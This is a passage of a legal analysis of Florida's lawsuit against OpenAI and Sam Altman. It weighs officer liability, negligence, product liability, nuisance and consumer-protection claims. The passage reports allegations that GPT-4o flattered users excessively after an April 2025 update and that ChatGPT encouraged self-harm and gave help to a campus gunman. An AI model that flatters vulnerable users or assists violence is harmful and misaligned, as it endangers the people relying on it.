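Spence, Peeler and Gregg all worked where the injuries happened. Altman did not, but distance alone would not protect him. In *Kerry's Bromeliad Nursery, Inc. v. Reiling* (1990), the Florida Third District Court of Appeal let a nursery sue the chief executive of a small firm for negligence after fiberglass panels he had made himself failed in a rainstorm. The court cited an earlier case that had allowed a negligent-design claim against the officer of a construction business. Signing a document can also count as taking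 part. Florida Construction Legal Updates' *Party Cannot Skirt Out of the Very Fraud It Perpetrates* quotes a ruling that a company's president could be personally liable for false statements in loan documents, even though he had signed them for the company. A launch approval signed by Altman would help Florida far more than the general allegation that he directed ChatGPT's design.

### Veil piercing and the responsible corporate officer doctrine

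The state could also have tried to reach Altman through veil piercing, which would make OpenAI's owners pay its debts, but it does not plead this. In *Dania Jai-Alai Palace v. Sykes* (1984), a personal injury case, the Florida Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must show both control of the company and improper conduct, such as using the company to mislead or defraud creditors. Florida accuses OpenAI of deceiving consumers, which is different from accusing its owners of setting up a sham company. Altman also received no shares in the 2025 restructuring, so a doctrine about owners would be an odd fit for him.

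The responsible corporate officer doctrine would suit Florida's allegations much better. It comes from criminal prosecutions under public health laws. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, when federal inspectors found signs of rodents in its Baltimore warehouse. He had left sanitation to subordinates, but a jury convicted him under the federal food safety law. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction because his position gave him the authority and responsibility to prevent the violation or correct it promptly. An executive can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to do either.

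Altman would struggle to claim that he was powerless to delay a ChatGPT release. But *Park* interpreted a federal statute that puts a duty on responsible managers, and Florida's negligence and product liability counts don't rest on such a statute. The nuisance count cites section 823.01 of the Florida Statutes, which makes some nuisances a misdemeanor. A prosecutor might try to build a *Park* theory on that section, but this is a civil case and the state has not tried to. Under the rule that applies here, the authority to stop something is relevant but not enough to make an officer liable.

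### The federal rulings on Zuckerberg

A federal court has already applied this kind of rule to the founder of a technology company. In 2024 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge in California who later presided over Musk's trial against OpenAI, twice dismissed Mark Zuckerberg from the youth social media litigation. That litigation combined hundreds of suits alleging that Meta, Google, ByteDance and Snap had designed their platforms to foster compulsive use by minors. Plaintiffs in 25 of the suits also sued Zuckerberg personally, but only for fraudulently or negligently concealing and misrepresenting the dangers.

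*Order Granting Defendant Mark Zuckerberg's Motion to Dismiss with Leave to Amend* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, April 2024) explains the judge's first ruling. The plaintiffs had narrowed their case to what Zuckerberg failed to say, and silence is wrongful only if a person has a duty to speak. They argued that he had this duty because he knew more than the public, had disclosed only some of the facts and was famous. The judge rejected all three arguments. The users had no dealings with Zuckerberg himself, and a duty based on fame would have applied to "any individual recognizable to the public." She let the plaintiffs amend their complaint to argue that he had participated in Meta's own concealment.

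At a hearing in July, she seemed sympathetic to that theory. She said many chief executives are hands-off, but "it's not clear to me that Mr. Zuckerberg is one of them" (Atkins, 2024, *Judge Questions Zuckerberg's Bid To Dodge Liability In MDL*). In November she dismissed him anyway, writing: "Control of corporate activity alone is insufficient" (Courthouse News, *Zuckerberg scores win in sprawling case over addictive nature of Facebook, Instagram*). That article mistakenly describes the plaintiffs as 33 states. They were individual users, and the states suing Meta in the same proceeding had not brought these claims.

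The plaintiffs had more detail about Zuckerberg than Florida has about Altman. They alleged that he had stopped a ban on camera filters that imitate plastic surgery, against the advice of almost two dozen experts. This did not help them, according to *FTC Take Note* (2024) by the law firm ZwillGen, which welcomed the ruling. The alleged wrong was hiding information, and keeping the filters does not show that he told anyone to hide anything. The judge also thought that treating control as participation would "dissolve the distinction between a chief executive and the corporation."

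The judge left open the possibility that discovery would reveal "a more active participation," according to Bloomberg Law's *Zuckerberg Avoids Personal Liability in Meta Addiction Suits*. The plaintiffs' lawyer said they would keep pursuing the matter, Silicon Republic's *Zuckerberg not liable in social media harm lawsuits, judge rules* reported. No appeals court is known to have reviewed the ruling. The plaintiffs' claims against Meta were still pending, so they would ordinarily have to wait for the rest of the case to end before appealing.

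Gonzalez Rogers applied the law of 13 states, and Florida was not among them. Her reasoning still weakens the state's broadest allegations, that Altman "personally directed" ChatGPT's design and "generally controlled" what OpenAI did. It weakens the GPT-4o allegation much less. Keeping a harmful filter is an act of design rather than concealment, so that decision might have counted as taking part in the wrong if the users had sued Zuckerberg over Instagram's design. Florida does sue Altman over design and testing, so an order from him to cut the testing short would be part of the wrong.

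### Whether Altman owed the public a duty of his own

Florida's account of the duty in Count V fits OpenAI better than Altman. The Florida Attorney General alleges in paragraph 244 of the complaint that the defendants took on their duties voluntarily, "as a condition for the privilege of selling and distributing ChatGPT in Florida," but Altman does not personally sell ChatGPT. In Count VI, the state adds that each defendant owed a duty "to the State," which is hard to understand because the dangers it lists, such as addiction, cognitive decline, suicide and violence, are dangers to people.

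A better argument rests on *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.* (1992), in which the Florida Supreme Court held that anyone whose conduct creates a foreseeable zone of risk must take reasonable care to protect others from it. The plaintiff had been digging with a mechanical trencher when its blade struck an underground power cable. The court treated duty as a fairly low threshold and left most questions about the particular accident to the jury. If Altman ordered the release of a model he knew his staff had not properly checked, he arguably created a risk to its users.

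Altman's lawyers would cite *McElveen*, under which an officer is liable only if he owed the injured person a personal duty. Peeler owed that duty to a boy playing in front of him, whereas Altman would have to owe it to hundreds of millions of users and anyone they might attack. The Sheffields' case is also awkward for the state because, like this one, it involved distant officers and a killing by someone else.

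Whether Altman had a personal duty probably depends on the allegation. A court could reasonably find one if he personally took over the decision about GPT-4o's testing, because he would then have done more than supervise. It would have much less reason to find a duty covering every answer ChatGPT gives. OpenAI's rules on who approves a release would be important evidence, since they should show whether the company had given the safety decision to him, to Murati or to a committee.

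Florida would next have to prove that Altman breached the duty by failing to act as a reasonably careful person in his position would have, given what he knew. Paragraph 166 cites OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for evaluating dangerous abilities, as requiring extensive tests. In Florida, a company's internal policy can be evidence of reasonable care, but breaking it is not automatically negligence. If staff told Altman that they needed another month and he refused without a good reason, a jury could find that he was careless. The answer would be different if the preparedness team had told him that a week was enough, as its representative later told the *Post*.

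### Whether the shortened testing harmed anyone in Florida

Causation is the biggest weakness in the negligence case against Altman. Florida requires a plaintiff to prove that the defendant's negligence more likely than not caused the injury. In *Gooding v. University Hospital Building* (1984), a man died of a ruptured aneurysm after emergency room staff failed to examine him properly. The state Supreme Court held that reducing his chance of survival was not enough for liability, and it ruled against his widow because her expert could not say that he would probably have survived with proper care.

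To meet that standard, Florida would have to show that if Altman had given the safety staff more time, their extra tests would have revealed how GPT-4o behaved with vulnerable people, and OpenAI would have fixed the behavior. The state would also have to show that the fix would still have been in place when a particular person in Florida used the model, and that it would have changed what happened to that person.

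In paragraph 169, the state names five people who used GPT-4o "to devastating effect": Adam Raine, Joshua Enneking, Jesse Van Rootselaar, Sam Nelson and Allan Brooks. Only Enneking lived in Florida. Raine lived in California, as did Nelson, who died of an overdose. Brooks and Van Rootselaar lived in Canada, and Van Rootselaar carried out a mass shooting in British Columbia. Their experiences may be good evidence of what the model could do, but the cases in California and Canada don't show injury to Floridians.

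Paragraph 169 does not mention the Florida State University gunman or the killings connected with the University of South Florida, which the state also links to ChatGPT. The gunman may well have used GPT-4o, since it was ChatGPT's main model in April 2025, and his chat logs should show which model he used. But OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so rushed testing of that model could not have directly caused any advice ChatGPT gave after that.

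GPT-4o also changed a good deal between May 2024 and the events in the complaint. The state quotes OpenAI's admission about overly supportive answers, but OpenAI was referring to an update of April 25, 2025, which it withdrew within days. Adam Raine died two weeks before that update and the Florida State University shooting took place eight days before it, so the fault it introduced cannot explain either event. Tests in May 2024 also could not have caught a fault that OpenAI added almost a year later.

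The state could reasonably respond that the April update only exaggerated a tendency GPT-4o had from the start, and that longer test conversations in 2024 would have exposed it. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. An expert with access to the original model could test the state's theory by running the conversations that the staff never had time for. Florida would still have to prove that Altman refused that kind of testing. The team that had one week was looking for catastrophic risks.

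The later decisions may be a better basis for the claim. In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations, and it approved the overly flattering update despite some testers' doubts. If Altman personally approved either change, that decision would be more directly linked to later injuries than the 2024 launch. The state alleges in paragraph 42 that he chose which features went into production, but it does not mention either decision.

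Enneking's suicide raises a further difficulty. Florida courts have generally refused to hold one person liable for another's suicide unless that person had a special duty to prevent it, as a hospital has toward its psychiatric patients. Families suing chatbot companies argue that a product encouraging a suicide is different from a bystander failing to prevent one. The distinction is fair, but it concerns what ChatGPT said and does not give Altman a special relationship with Enneking.

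### Gross negligence

Count VI is the only negligence count in which Florida describes something Altman did, namely his alleged push to release GPT-4o. Under Florida law, gross negligence requires a clear and present danger well beyond ordinary risk, awareness of that danger, and conscious disregard of the consequences.

The phrase "or should have been aware" in paragraph 254 would be enough for ordinary negligence, but it is too weak here because a person cannot consciously disregard a danger he failed to notice. Florida needs evidence that somebody told Altman what might happen to users and that he went ahead. A written warning that GPT-4o encouraged suicidal users would come close. A complaint that the tests were "squeezed" would fall well short, because staff can object to a rushed schedule and still expect the product to pass.

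Altman's general warnings about AI do not supply the missing evidence, because they mostly concerned future systems. Count VI is the most specific count against him, but it needs the strongest proof and has all of Count V's causation problems. If the state proved it, Altman could face punitive as well as compensatory damages.

### Whether an officer can be strictly liable

Florida would not have to prove that Altman was careless under Counts VII and VIII. The state Supreme Court adopted strict product liability in *West v. Caterpillar Tractor Co.* (1976). Under that rule, a manufacturer that puts a defective and unreasonably dangerous product on the market is liable for the injuries the product causes, even if the manufacturer was careful. Florida courts have extended the rule to other businesses that supply products. In *Samuel Friedland Family Enterprises v. Amoroso* (1994), for example,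 it covered a business that leased out a sailboat whose defective part broke and injured a hotel guest.

Altman is not in the business of selling or leasing ChatGPT. OpenAI OpCo runs the service and collects the subscription money. The state alleges in paragraph 261 that all the defendants carry out every stage of the business, from designing and testing ChatGPT to advertising and distributing it. That is plausible for the companies taken together but plainly untrue of Altman in several respects. The judges who created strict liability reasoned that a business can spread the cost of injuries through its prices and press its suppliers for safer goods, but an officer sets prices only on the company's behalf.

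The state could argue that Altman in effect made the product, but none of the Florida officer cases discussed above involved strict liability. Even in *Kerry's*, where Reiling, a chief executive, made the defective panels himself, the nursery sued him for negligence, and the court allowed the claim because he was allegedly at fault.

Strict liability is also in tension with the participation rule. Under *White*, an officer is liable only for "personal (as opposed to technical or vicarious) fault," and strict liability requires no fault. To hold Altman strictly liable, a court would have to either drop the personal-fault requirement or require proof that he was careless, in which case the claim would add little to Count V. Altman should win on Counts VII and VIII even if OpenAI loses.

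Count VIII has the further problem that a claim that he failed to warn users is close to the one Gonzalez Rogers rejected, because both are based on a defendant's silence. She was considering misrepresentation rather than product liability, but if Altman is not the seller, the state has to explain why he personally had to warn people who dealt only with his company.

### Whether ChatGPT is a product

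OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is not a product would, if accepted, defeat the strict liability counts against every defendant, and it has respectable precedent. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms they had picked after consulting an encyclopedia. The federal appeals court in California held that they could not sue the publisher for a defective product, because a book's ideas, unlike its paper and binding, are not a product. But the judges suggested that software might be treated differently when it fails to do what its makers designed it to do.

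ChatGPT resembles both the book and the software. It supplies information in words, like the encyclopedia, but OpenAI designed the system that writes them, including its memory and tone. The federal judge in *Garcia* treated Character.AI's app as a product where the claim concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. Florida's complaints about missing age checks and default memory would fit that approach, but its complaint that ChatGPT gave unreliable tax advice would not.

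The state's own wording weakens its strict liability claim, which does not cover services. The state alleges in paragraph 262 that ChatGPT is a product, but in paragraph 37 it says that chatbots like ChatGPT "provide an online service." Count IV also depends on ChatGPT being an online service, because COPPA regulates online services. Florida can reply that ChatGPT may be a service under a privacy law and a product under the common law, which treats a rented sailboat as a product. Paragraph 263 is harder to defend. There the state uses the usual wording for manufactured goods and alleges that ChatGPT is defective "when it leaves Defendants' control," although ChatGPT runs on computers that OpenAI controls and the company can change it at any time.

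If ChatGPT is a product, the test for a defect is fairly favorable to the state. In *Aubin v. Union Carbide Corp.* (2015), an asbestos case, the Florida Supreme Court kept the "consumer expectations" test, under which a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The court declined to require plaintiffs to prove that a safer design was available. Few people would expect a chatbot to suggest self-harm to a teenager. Florida also pleads safer designs, but one of its examples, that OpenAI could have listened to its scientists and kept its safety teams, concerns how the company was run rather than how the product was designed.

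### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with health, safety or other rights shared by the public. Traditional examples are a blocked road and a factory that fouls a town's air. Florida asks the court to find that the "marketing, promotion, sale, and distribution" of ChatGPT is a nuisance, and the state would then have to show that Altman is responsible for it. Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* described a broader request, to have both Altman and ChatGPT declared a nuisance.

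Altman's authority over OpenAI is more relevant to the nuisance count than to the others. Courts commonly ask whether the defendant controlled the source of the harm. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a person can be liable for a nuisance if he participates "to a substantial extent" in the activity that causes it. Section 60.05 of the Florida Statutes, which the state cites, allows the attorney general to sue the people who maintain a nuisance, so it is not limited to companies. Altman runs the business and could presumably order a change to ChatGPT. A judge following Gonzalez Rogers would still ask which harmful activity he took part in, and the state's only example is the GPT-4o launch.

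Section 60.05 covers nuisances as defined in section 823.05, which is mainly about places, such as buildings used for illegal gambling or drug dealing. A chatbot that people use on their phones does not fit that definition easily. The state also relies on the common law, and would probably need to, because the common law is more flexible.

Florida's courts have been inconsistent on nuisance claims over products. Miami-Dade County sued gun manufacturers in 1999 to recover the public cost of shootings and to make the companies change their designs. The trial judge dismissed the case, partly because the manufacturers did not control what people did with guns after selling them. In *Penelas v. Arms Technology* (2001), the Third District Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal, objecting that the county was asking judges to regulate an industry, which was the legislature's job.

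The state has had more success with opioids. Florida's attorney general sued manufacturers, distributors and pharmacy chains for public nuisance, among other claims. Walgreens settled for $683 million in 2022 after the trial had begun, so no Florida appeals court ruled on the nuisance theory. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that Oklahoma's nuisance law did not cover making and selling a lawful medicine.

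ChatGPT fits within nuisance law more easily than a gun in one respect, because OpenAI continues to operate ChatGPT and can see and change what it does, while a manufacturer loses control of a gun when it sells it. That addresses one objection in *Penelas* but not the other, since Florida is asking a judge to decide how an AI company should test its models and check its users' ages. It is also unclear whether thousands of separate private conversations interfere with a right that the public holds in common or cause many individual injuries.

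### Defenses that would protect OpenAI and Altman alike

Altman could also benefit from arguments unrelated to his role, because he cannot have taken part in a common-law wrong that OpenAI did not commit. The Florida State University cases in federal court are the best guide to what the company will argue. *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026) reports that several victims have sued, including a survivor who filed against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August.

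**Crimes by third parties.** In an earlier motion in one of those cases, OpenAI argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In October 2026, OpenAI added its argument about the criminal use of factual information, Law360 reported. No ruling on these motions is publicly known.

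In Florida, a careless defendant can still be liable for harm caused by someone else's crime, usually if the crime was foreseeable. OpenAI warned in its own report on GPT-4 that the model might give advice on committing crimes, so it is difficult to call the general danger unforeseeable. The company has a stronger argument if ChatGPT only repeated facts anyone could find in a library, and a weaker one if it helped the gunman choose a time or target. A defense based on the gunman's crime would not defeat the claims about suicide, dependence or bad advice.

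Uthmeier's lobbying for a new law may help OpenAI here. The law would impose heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring on technology companies whose chatbots are involved in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. OpenAI could argue that he wouldn't need a new law if existing law already made the company liable. He could fairly answer that the proposal adds penalties and makes the cases easier to prove.

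OpenAI can argue that the First Amendment limits liability for ChatGPT's answers, either because they are speech or because users have a right to receive them. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reported that the wife of one of the men killed at Florida State University is contesting such a defense. The judge in *Garcia* declined, at an early stage, to treat a chatbot's output as speech. Even if the output is speech, the First Amendment would not protect some of it. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers after a reader followed it to commit three murders. But the publisher had conceded for the purposes of the case that it intended to help criminals, and OpenAI will not make a similar concession.

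The First Amendment defense is less useful against a claim about testing or age checks, which concerns how OpenAI built and supplied ChatGPT. It also helps Altman personally, because his interviews about the future of AI are his own speech on a public issue. The state can use them as evidence of what he knew but would have trouble holding him liable for them.

Section 230, a federal law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Social media companies constantly rely on it. Gonzalez Rogers used it in October 2024 to bar several of the states' claims against Meta, Courthouse News reported. OpenAI is in a weaker position because ChatGPT composes its answers instead of only displaying what other people have posted. OpenAI could reply that the answers draw on other people's writing and respond to a user's request. That argument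 is hard to win because the law doesn't protect anyone who is even partly responsible for creating the content.

In most of these counts, Florida states that its attorney general may bring common law claims "as the public interest requires." A federal appeals court accepted a broad version of that power in *State ex rel. Shevin v. Exxon Corp.* (1976), an antitrust case. But the power to sue doesn't make the state the injured party. If ChatGPT's design contributed to a death, the claim for that death ordinarily belongs to the victim's estate and family, and some estates and families are already suing. This is a problem for the negligence and product liability counts, which seek damages on behalf of "the State of Florida and its citizens" without separating what each has lost. The nuisance count avoids it because protecting the public from nuisances is a traditional job of the attorney general.

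Florida faced a similar problem when it sued the tobacco industry in the 1990s to recover the cost of treating smokers. Its legislature first passed a law in 1994 that let the state sue for its own Medicaid spending and use statistics to prove causation. The state Supreme Court upheld most of that law in 1996, and the companies settled the following year for $11.3 billion. Florida cites no comparable law for chatbots in its complaint against OpenAI and Altman, so on these counts it would have to identify its own losses and prove what caused them under the ordinary rules.

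## The consumer protection counts

Counts I to IV rest on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act (FDUTPA), so Florida can win them without showing that Altman owed ChatGPT's users a duty of care. Florida judges have borrowed a rule from federal consumer cases that an individual can be liable for a company's deception if he knew about it and could control it. It is easier to hold a chief executive liable under that rule than under the personal participation rule that governs the tort counts.

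### What the state must prove about the practices

FDUTPA bans unfair, unconscionable and deceptive practices in "trade or commerce," a phrase broad enough to cover a free chatbot. In Count I, the Florida Attorney General's Office relies on two definitions of an unfair practice. In *PNR v. Beacon Property Management* (2003), the state Supreme Court defined it as one that conflicts with settled public policy and is unethical, oppressive or seriously harmful to consumers. An appeals court used a stricter definition in *Porsche Cars North America v. Diamond* (2014), which requires a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits.

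The Porsche case was about headlights that thieves could easily steal. The court reasoned that an owner who knew about the thefts might have avoided the loss, so a single class action could not settle every owner's claim. ChatGPT's users also differ in how well they can avoid harm. An adult who trusted its tax advice, despite the on-screen notice that it can make mistakes, could have asked an accountant, while a lonely 12-year-old is much less able to protect herself.

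For Count II, Florida must show that consumers had no meaningful choice and that the terms were unreasonably one-sided. The more oppressive the terms, the less proof a court needs that consumers lacked a choice. In the state's case against the real estate company MV Realty, for example, the Hillsborough County Circuit Court's September 2024 *Order on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment* found the company's contracts unconscionable without a trial. MV Realty paid homeowners a small sum for the right to sell their homes. Its take-it-or-leave-it contracts lasted 40 years and let it collect 3% of a home's value if the owner broke the agreement.

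Count III alleges deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. Unlike in a fraud case, Florida does not have to prove that anyone relied on a statement. It must prove actual damages only if it seeks them on consumers' behalf, so it can obtain an injunction without proving them. It can therefore avoid much of the causation problem in its negligence case, where it has to link Altman's decisions to particular injuries.

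Count IV uses a breach of COPPA to prove a breach of FDUTPA. Florida courts have accepted similar claims based on federal franchise and telemarketing rules and a state law on household movers, so this use of COPPA is fairly conventional. Florida still has to prove that OpenAI violated COPPA.

### Where the control-and-knowledge test comes from

Federal judges developed the test in cases about telephone sales. Thomas McCann and James Weiland owned companies that sold discount "vacation passports" by phone, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, sued the men and their companies. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Amy Travel Service, Inc* (1989), the Seventh Circuit upheld an order making both men personally liable for refunds. The FTC had to prove that they took part in the deception or had authority to control it, and that they had some knowledge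 of it. Reckless indifference to the truth or deliberate avoidance of it counted as knowledge, and the FTC did not have to prove that they meant to defraud anyone.

The federal appeals court that covers Florida took the same approach in *FTC v. Gem Merchandising* (1996). It upheld the liability of an individual who had direct control over a company's activities and knew of its illegal practices.

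FDUTPA gave Florida judges a reason to follow these cases because it requires them to give "great weight" to how the FTC and the federal courts interpret the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices. Lawyers usually credit the Florida First District Court of Appeal's *Office of the Attorney General v. Wyndham International, Inc.* (2004) with bringing the test to Florida, although the court was deciding whether it had jurisdiction over four employees, not whether they were liable.

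In 2001 the Wyndham hotel chain added an energy surcharge of about $2.50 a night to bills without telling guests when they booked. Florida's attorney general sued the company and four employees, alleging that each employee had taken part in the practice, directed it or had authority to control it. The court cited *Amy Travel* with approval but kept only two employees in the case. Emails showed that Jeff Wagoner had started the surcharge and William McCleave had worked out how to impose it, and both had written to hotels in Florida. The court removed Theodore Teng, the chief operating officer, from the case because no evidence showed that he had helped to develop or carry out the plan.

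*Wyndham* also affects the dispute over jurisdiction, because it allows a consumer protection claim to overcome the corporate shield doctrine even if the state has not sued for fraud. This applies only to a defendant who played a leading part in a practice aimed at Florida. Altman's position is closer to Teng's than to Wagoner's, because the state has cited no message from him about users in Florida.

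Judges now quote *KC Leisure, Inc. v. Haber*, a 2008 decision by Florida's Fifth District Court of Appeal, more than any other on personal liability. Relay Transportation had charged $50,000 for a franchise to sell and rent electric vehicles. Lawrence Haber, one of its officers, allegedly knew that federal rules required disclosures to the buyer and helped devise a "license agreement" to collect the money without making them. The trial judge ruled that FDUTPA applied only to the company. The appeals court reversed and allowed the claim against Haber.

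### Whether control is enough without participation

Both sides can quote *KC Leisure*. The court set out the federal test, under which "some measure of control" can be enough to hold an officer liable, though the officer must also have had knowledge before he can be made to repay money. It then wrote that Florida law had "similarly" long required a plaintiff to allege that the individual "was a direct participant in the improper dealings." The two rules can produce different results when a chief executive learns of a misleading advertisement and lets it run, because he could have controlled it but did not obviously take part in it. The court did not have to choose between the rules because Haber had allegedly helped to plan the scheme.

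Later appeals have not settled which rule applies. In *Omer Bechor v. Simcenter, Inc* (2024), in Florida's Third District Court of Appeal, students at a flight school sued Henry George, whose separate company had let them use its accreditation to obtain loans. The court quoted both rules and found evidence that he "directed, controlled, and participated" in the deception. In *Thompson Nation Holdings LLC v. Nicollete Gonzalez* (2025), the same court mentioned only participation. Shawn Thompson owned two moving companies that had estimated $1,146 for a student's move and then billed her $4,389. He had personally refused to return her belongings unless she paid nearly all of it. None of these Florida appeals decisions made anyone pay for a practice he had only controlled and known about.

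Federal judges in Florida have been more willing to accept control and knowledge alone. *Report & Recommendation on Partial Motion to Dismiss* (2023), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, concerned a nursing school and Steven Hart, who ran both the school and its parent company. Hart argued that FDUTPA required more than control and knowledge. The magistrate judge disagreed, citing several earlier federal decisions. The students alleged that Hart sat on the school's executive committee, heard about student complaints and alone could approve exceptions to the school's financial rules. The judge thought these allegations were enough for the claims to continue, but noted that the result might change once there was evidence.

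The MV Realty ruling is more useful to Florida because it came from a state judge in a suit by the attorney general. The Hillsborough County Circuit Court wrote that an individual is liable if he took part in the practices, or if he knew or should have known of them and failed to control them. It held three executives liable, including the chief executive, Antony Mitchell, who argued that he had not invented the scheme. But it also found that all three had taken part. Mitchell had told investors that liens on customers' homes would protect their money, while the company told customers something very different.

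A judge in Highlands County would probably accept the control-and-knowledge test because so many courts have stated it. Altman could still argue on appeal that the "great weight" clause concerns what counts as unfair or deceptive, not who is liable for it. That reading is respectable, and several Florida decisions about direct participation support it.

Even so, the test gives the state an advantage. In the social media litigation, Judge Gonzalez Rogers treated Mark Zuckerberg's control of Meta as insufficient for personal liability in tort. Under the consumer protection test, control is half of what Florida must prove, and Altman can hardly deny having it, so the argument would mainly be about what he knew.

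### How the test works at a larger company

Many of the defendants in these cases ran small businesses, where judges readily assume that the boss controlled everything. OpenAI has thousands of employees, so cases against executives of large companies are a better guide. The most useful is the FTC's case against Corpay, a public company that sells fuel cards to businesses, and its chief executive, Ronald Clarke. In January 2026 the Eleventh Circuit largely upheld a judgment against both. It found Corpay liable on all five counts and Clarke on four, according to Orrick's *Eleventh Circuit rules in favor of FTC against 'deceptive' company* (2026). The court's interpretation of federal consumer law carries "great weight" under FDUTPA.

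JD Supra's *FTC Wins Eleventh Circuit Ruling Over Hidden Fees and Deceptive Marketing* lists internal messages, data on customer complaints and reports about fees among the evidence of Clarke's knowledge or involvement. He escaped the count about advertisements claiming that customers could limit some cards to fuel purchases. None of the communications the FTC cited "speak specifically to the 'fuel only' ads," the court explained, as quoted by Courthouse News. Although the court was otherwise unsympathetic to Clarke, it required proof that he knew about that particular claim. Florida would likewise have to prove that Altman knew about each specific practice.

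Executives can be held personally liable even at a company as large as Amazon. In September 2025 a federal judge in Seattle ruled that two Amazon executives would be personally liable for any violations the FTC proved in its case over how the company enrolled people in Prime, its subscription service. Amazon settled about a week later for $2.5 billion. The two men had overseen Prime itself, so their knowledge was easier to show than that of a chief executive several levels higher.

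The FTC's best-known order against a technology executive names James Cory Rellas, who ran the alcohol delivery company Drizly. Hackers took data on about 2.5 million customers in 2020. The FTC alleged that Rellas had put nobody senior in charge of security, although an incident two years earlier had exposed the problem. The final order, issued in January 2023, imposed no fine but required Drizly to destroy unneeded data and set up a security program. It also required Rellas to set up such a program at any future company he led that collected data on more than 25,000 people. Commissioner Christine Wilson objected to naming him because she thought the agency should not second-guess where a chief executive directs his attention.

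The allegations in a 2024 case against NGL Labs, which ran an anonymous messaging app popular with teenagers, are closer to Florida's. The FTC and Los Angeles prosecutors accused the company and its two founders of violating COPPA and falsely claiming that AI filtered out bullying. The defendants settled, agreeing to pay $5 million and to stop offering the app to anyone under 18. Because Drizly and NGL settled, neither case produced a ruling on whether the executives were liable.

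### Unfair practices and unconscionable terms

In Count I, Florida lists ten practices, including missing age checks, features that encourage compulsive use, and inadequate safety testing. The testing allegation would apply most directly to Altman if the state could prove that he overruled his safety staff, because he would then have taken part in the practice and known about it. Under FDUTPA, Florida would not need to show that he owed users a personal duty, but it would have to show that the shortened testing, which was for catastrophic risks, was likely to cause consumers substantial harm.

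Altman's posts give the state better evidence on some of the other practices, although it does not quote them in the complaint. On April 10, 2025, he announced on X that ChatGPT could now draw on all of a user's past conversations. On April 27, he wrote that recent updates had made GPT-4o "too sycophant-y and annoying" and that OpenAI was working on fixes. In September 2025, he wrote that the company needed to separate users under 18 from adults and was building a system to predict their ages. He evidently knew about the expanded memory, the flattery and the lack of reliable age checks by those dates.

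Altman's knowledge of the feature doesn't prove that he knew it hurt people. The post's word "annoying" is mild for something that Florida blames for delusions and suicides, and the post also shows that Altman wanted it fixed. His knowledge of the more serious allegations is easier to prove from August 2025, when Adam Raine's parents sued him. A lawsuit doesn't prove its allegations, but after that date he could not plausibly say that nobody had told him about the danger. The state would have a stronger case over what OpenAI continued to do after the Raine suit than over the launch of GPT-4o.

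The failure to warn also fits Count I better than Count III. In *International Harvester* (1984), a tractor maker had not adequately warned farmers that hot fuel could spray from the tank, and about a dozen people were seriously burned. The FTC decided that this failure to warn was unfair but not deceptive. Florida could use that decision to argue that a rare but severe danger requires a warning even if a company never said its product was safe.

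Count II is the weakest of the four, even against OpenAI. Florida alleges that ChatGPT's terms are take-it-or-leave-it, which is true of most online services, but identifies no unreasonably one-sided term. It complains instead about misleading safety claims and missing protections, which the other counts already cover. The state could argue that FDUTPA's ban on unconscionable "acts or practices" is broader than contract law, but its complaint quotes the contract-law test. The state also alleges nothing about Altman's role in writing the terms. At MV Realty, by contrast, the founder had helped design the agreements and signed nearly all of them.

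### Which statements were Altman's own

Most of the statements behind Count III came from OpenAI. The table includes one later remark by Altman that the state did not quote.

| Statement | Who made it | Specific claim or sales talk |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" | OpenAI, on LinkedIn | Fairly specific, and a parent might rely on it |
| Safety is "core to our mission" | OpenAI, on its website | A general aim that is hard to disprove |
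| ChatGPT can help run a 2,000-acre farm or a family tamale business | OpenAI, in advertisements | Shows particular tasks but promises no level of accuracy |
| ChatGPT's agent "notably surpasses human performance" on data science tasks | OpenAI, on its blog | Specific and testable |
| GPT-5 is like a team of Ph.D.-level experts | Altman, at the model's launch | An exaggeration with a testable core |
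| OpenAI had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" | Altman, on X in October 2025 | Specific, and about safety |

The law lets sellers exaggerate if no reasonable person would take their words as fact. Altman's lawyers would say that nobody believes a phone contains a team of experts. Florida could answer that "Ph.D. level" describes a testable standard of knowledge. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and it outscored human experts. That gives the remark some factual support, though a high score in science doesn't mean that the model will give sound tax advice. On its own, the remark is a weak basis for holding Altman liable for deception.

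Altman's October 2025 post would be a better statement for Florida to rely on. In it, he explained why OpenAI would relax restrictions it had placed on ChatGPT over mental health concerns. A user could reasonably understand him to mean that the worst problems were under control. If he had read internal reports to the contrary, Florida would have a specific safety claim from Altman himself and evidence that he knew it was false. The state would need to amend its complaint to use the post, and OpenAI would point to the new protections it had introduced by then.

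The same post is also relevant to the allegation that ChatGPT deceives people by imitating human feelings. Altman wrote that users should be able to have the chatbot "respond in a very human-like way" or act like a friend if they wanted. He clearly knew about this feature and supported it. But an adult who chooses a friendlier setting knows he is talking to software, so the claim is more persuasive for children and people who are already losing touch with reality.

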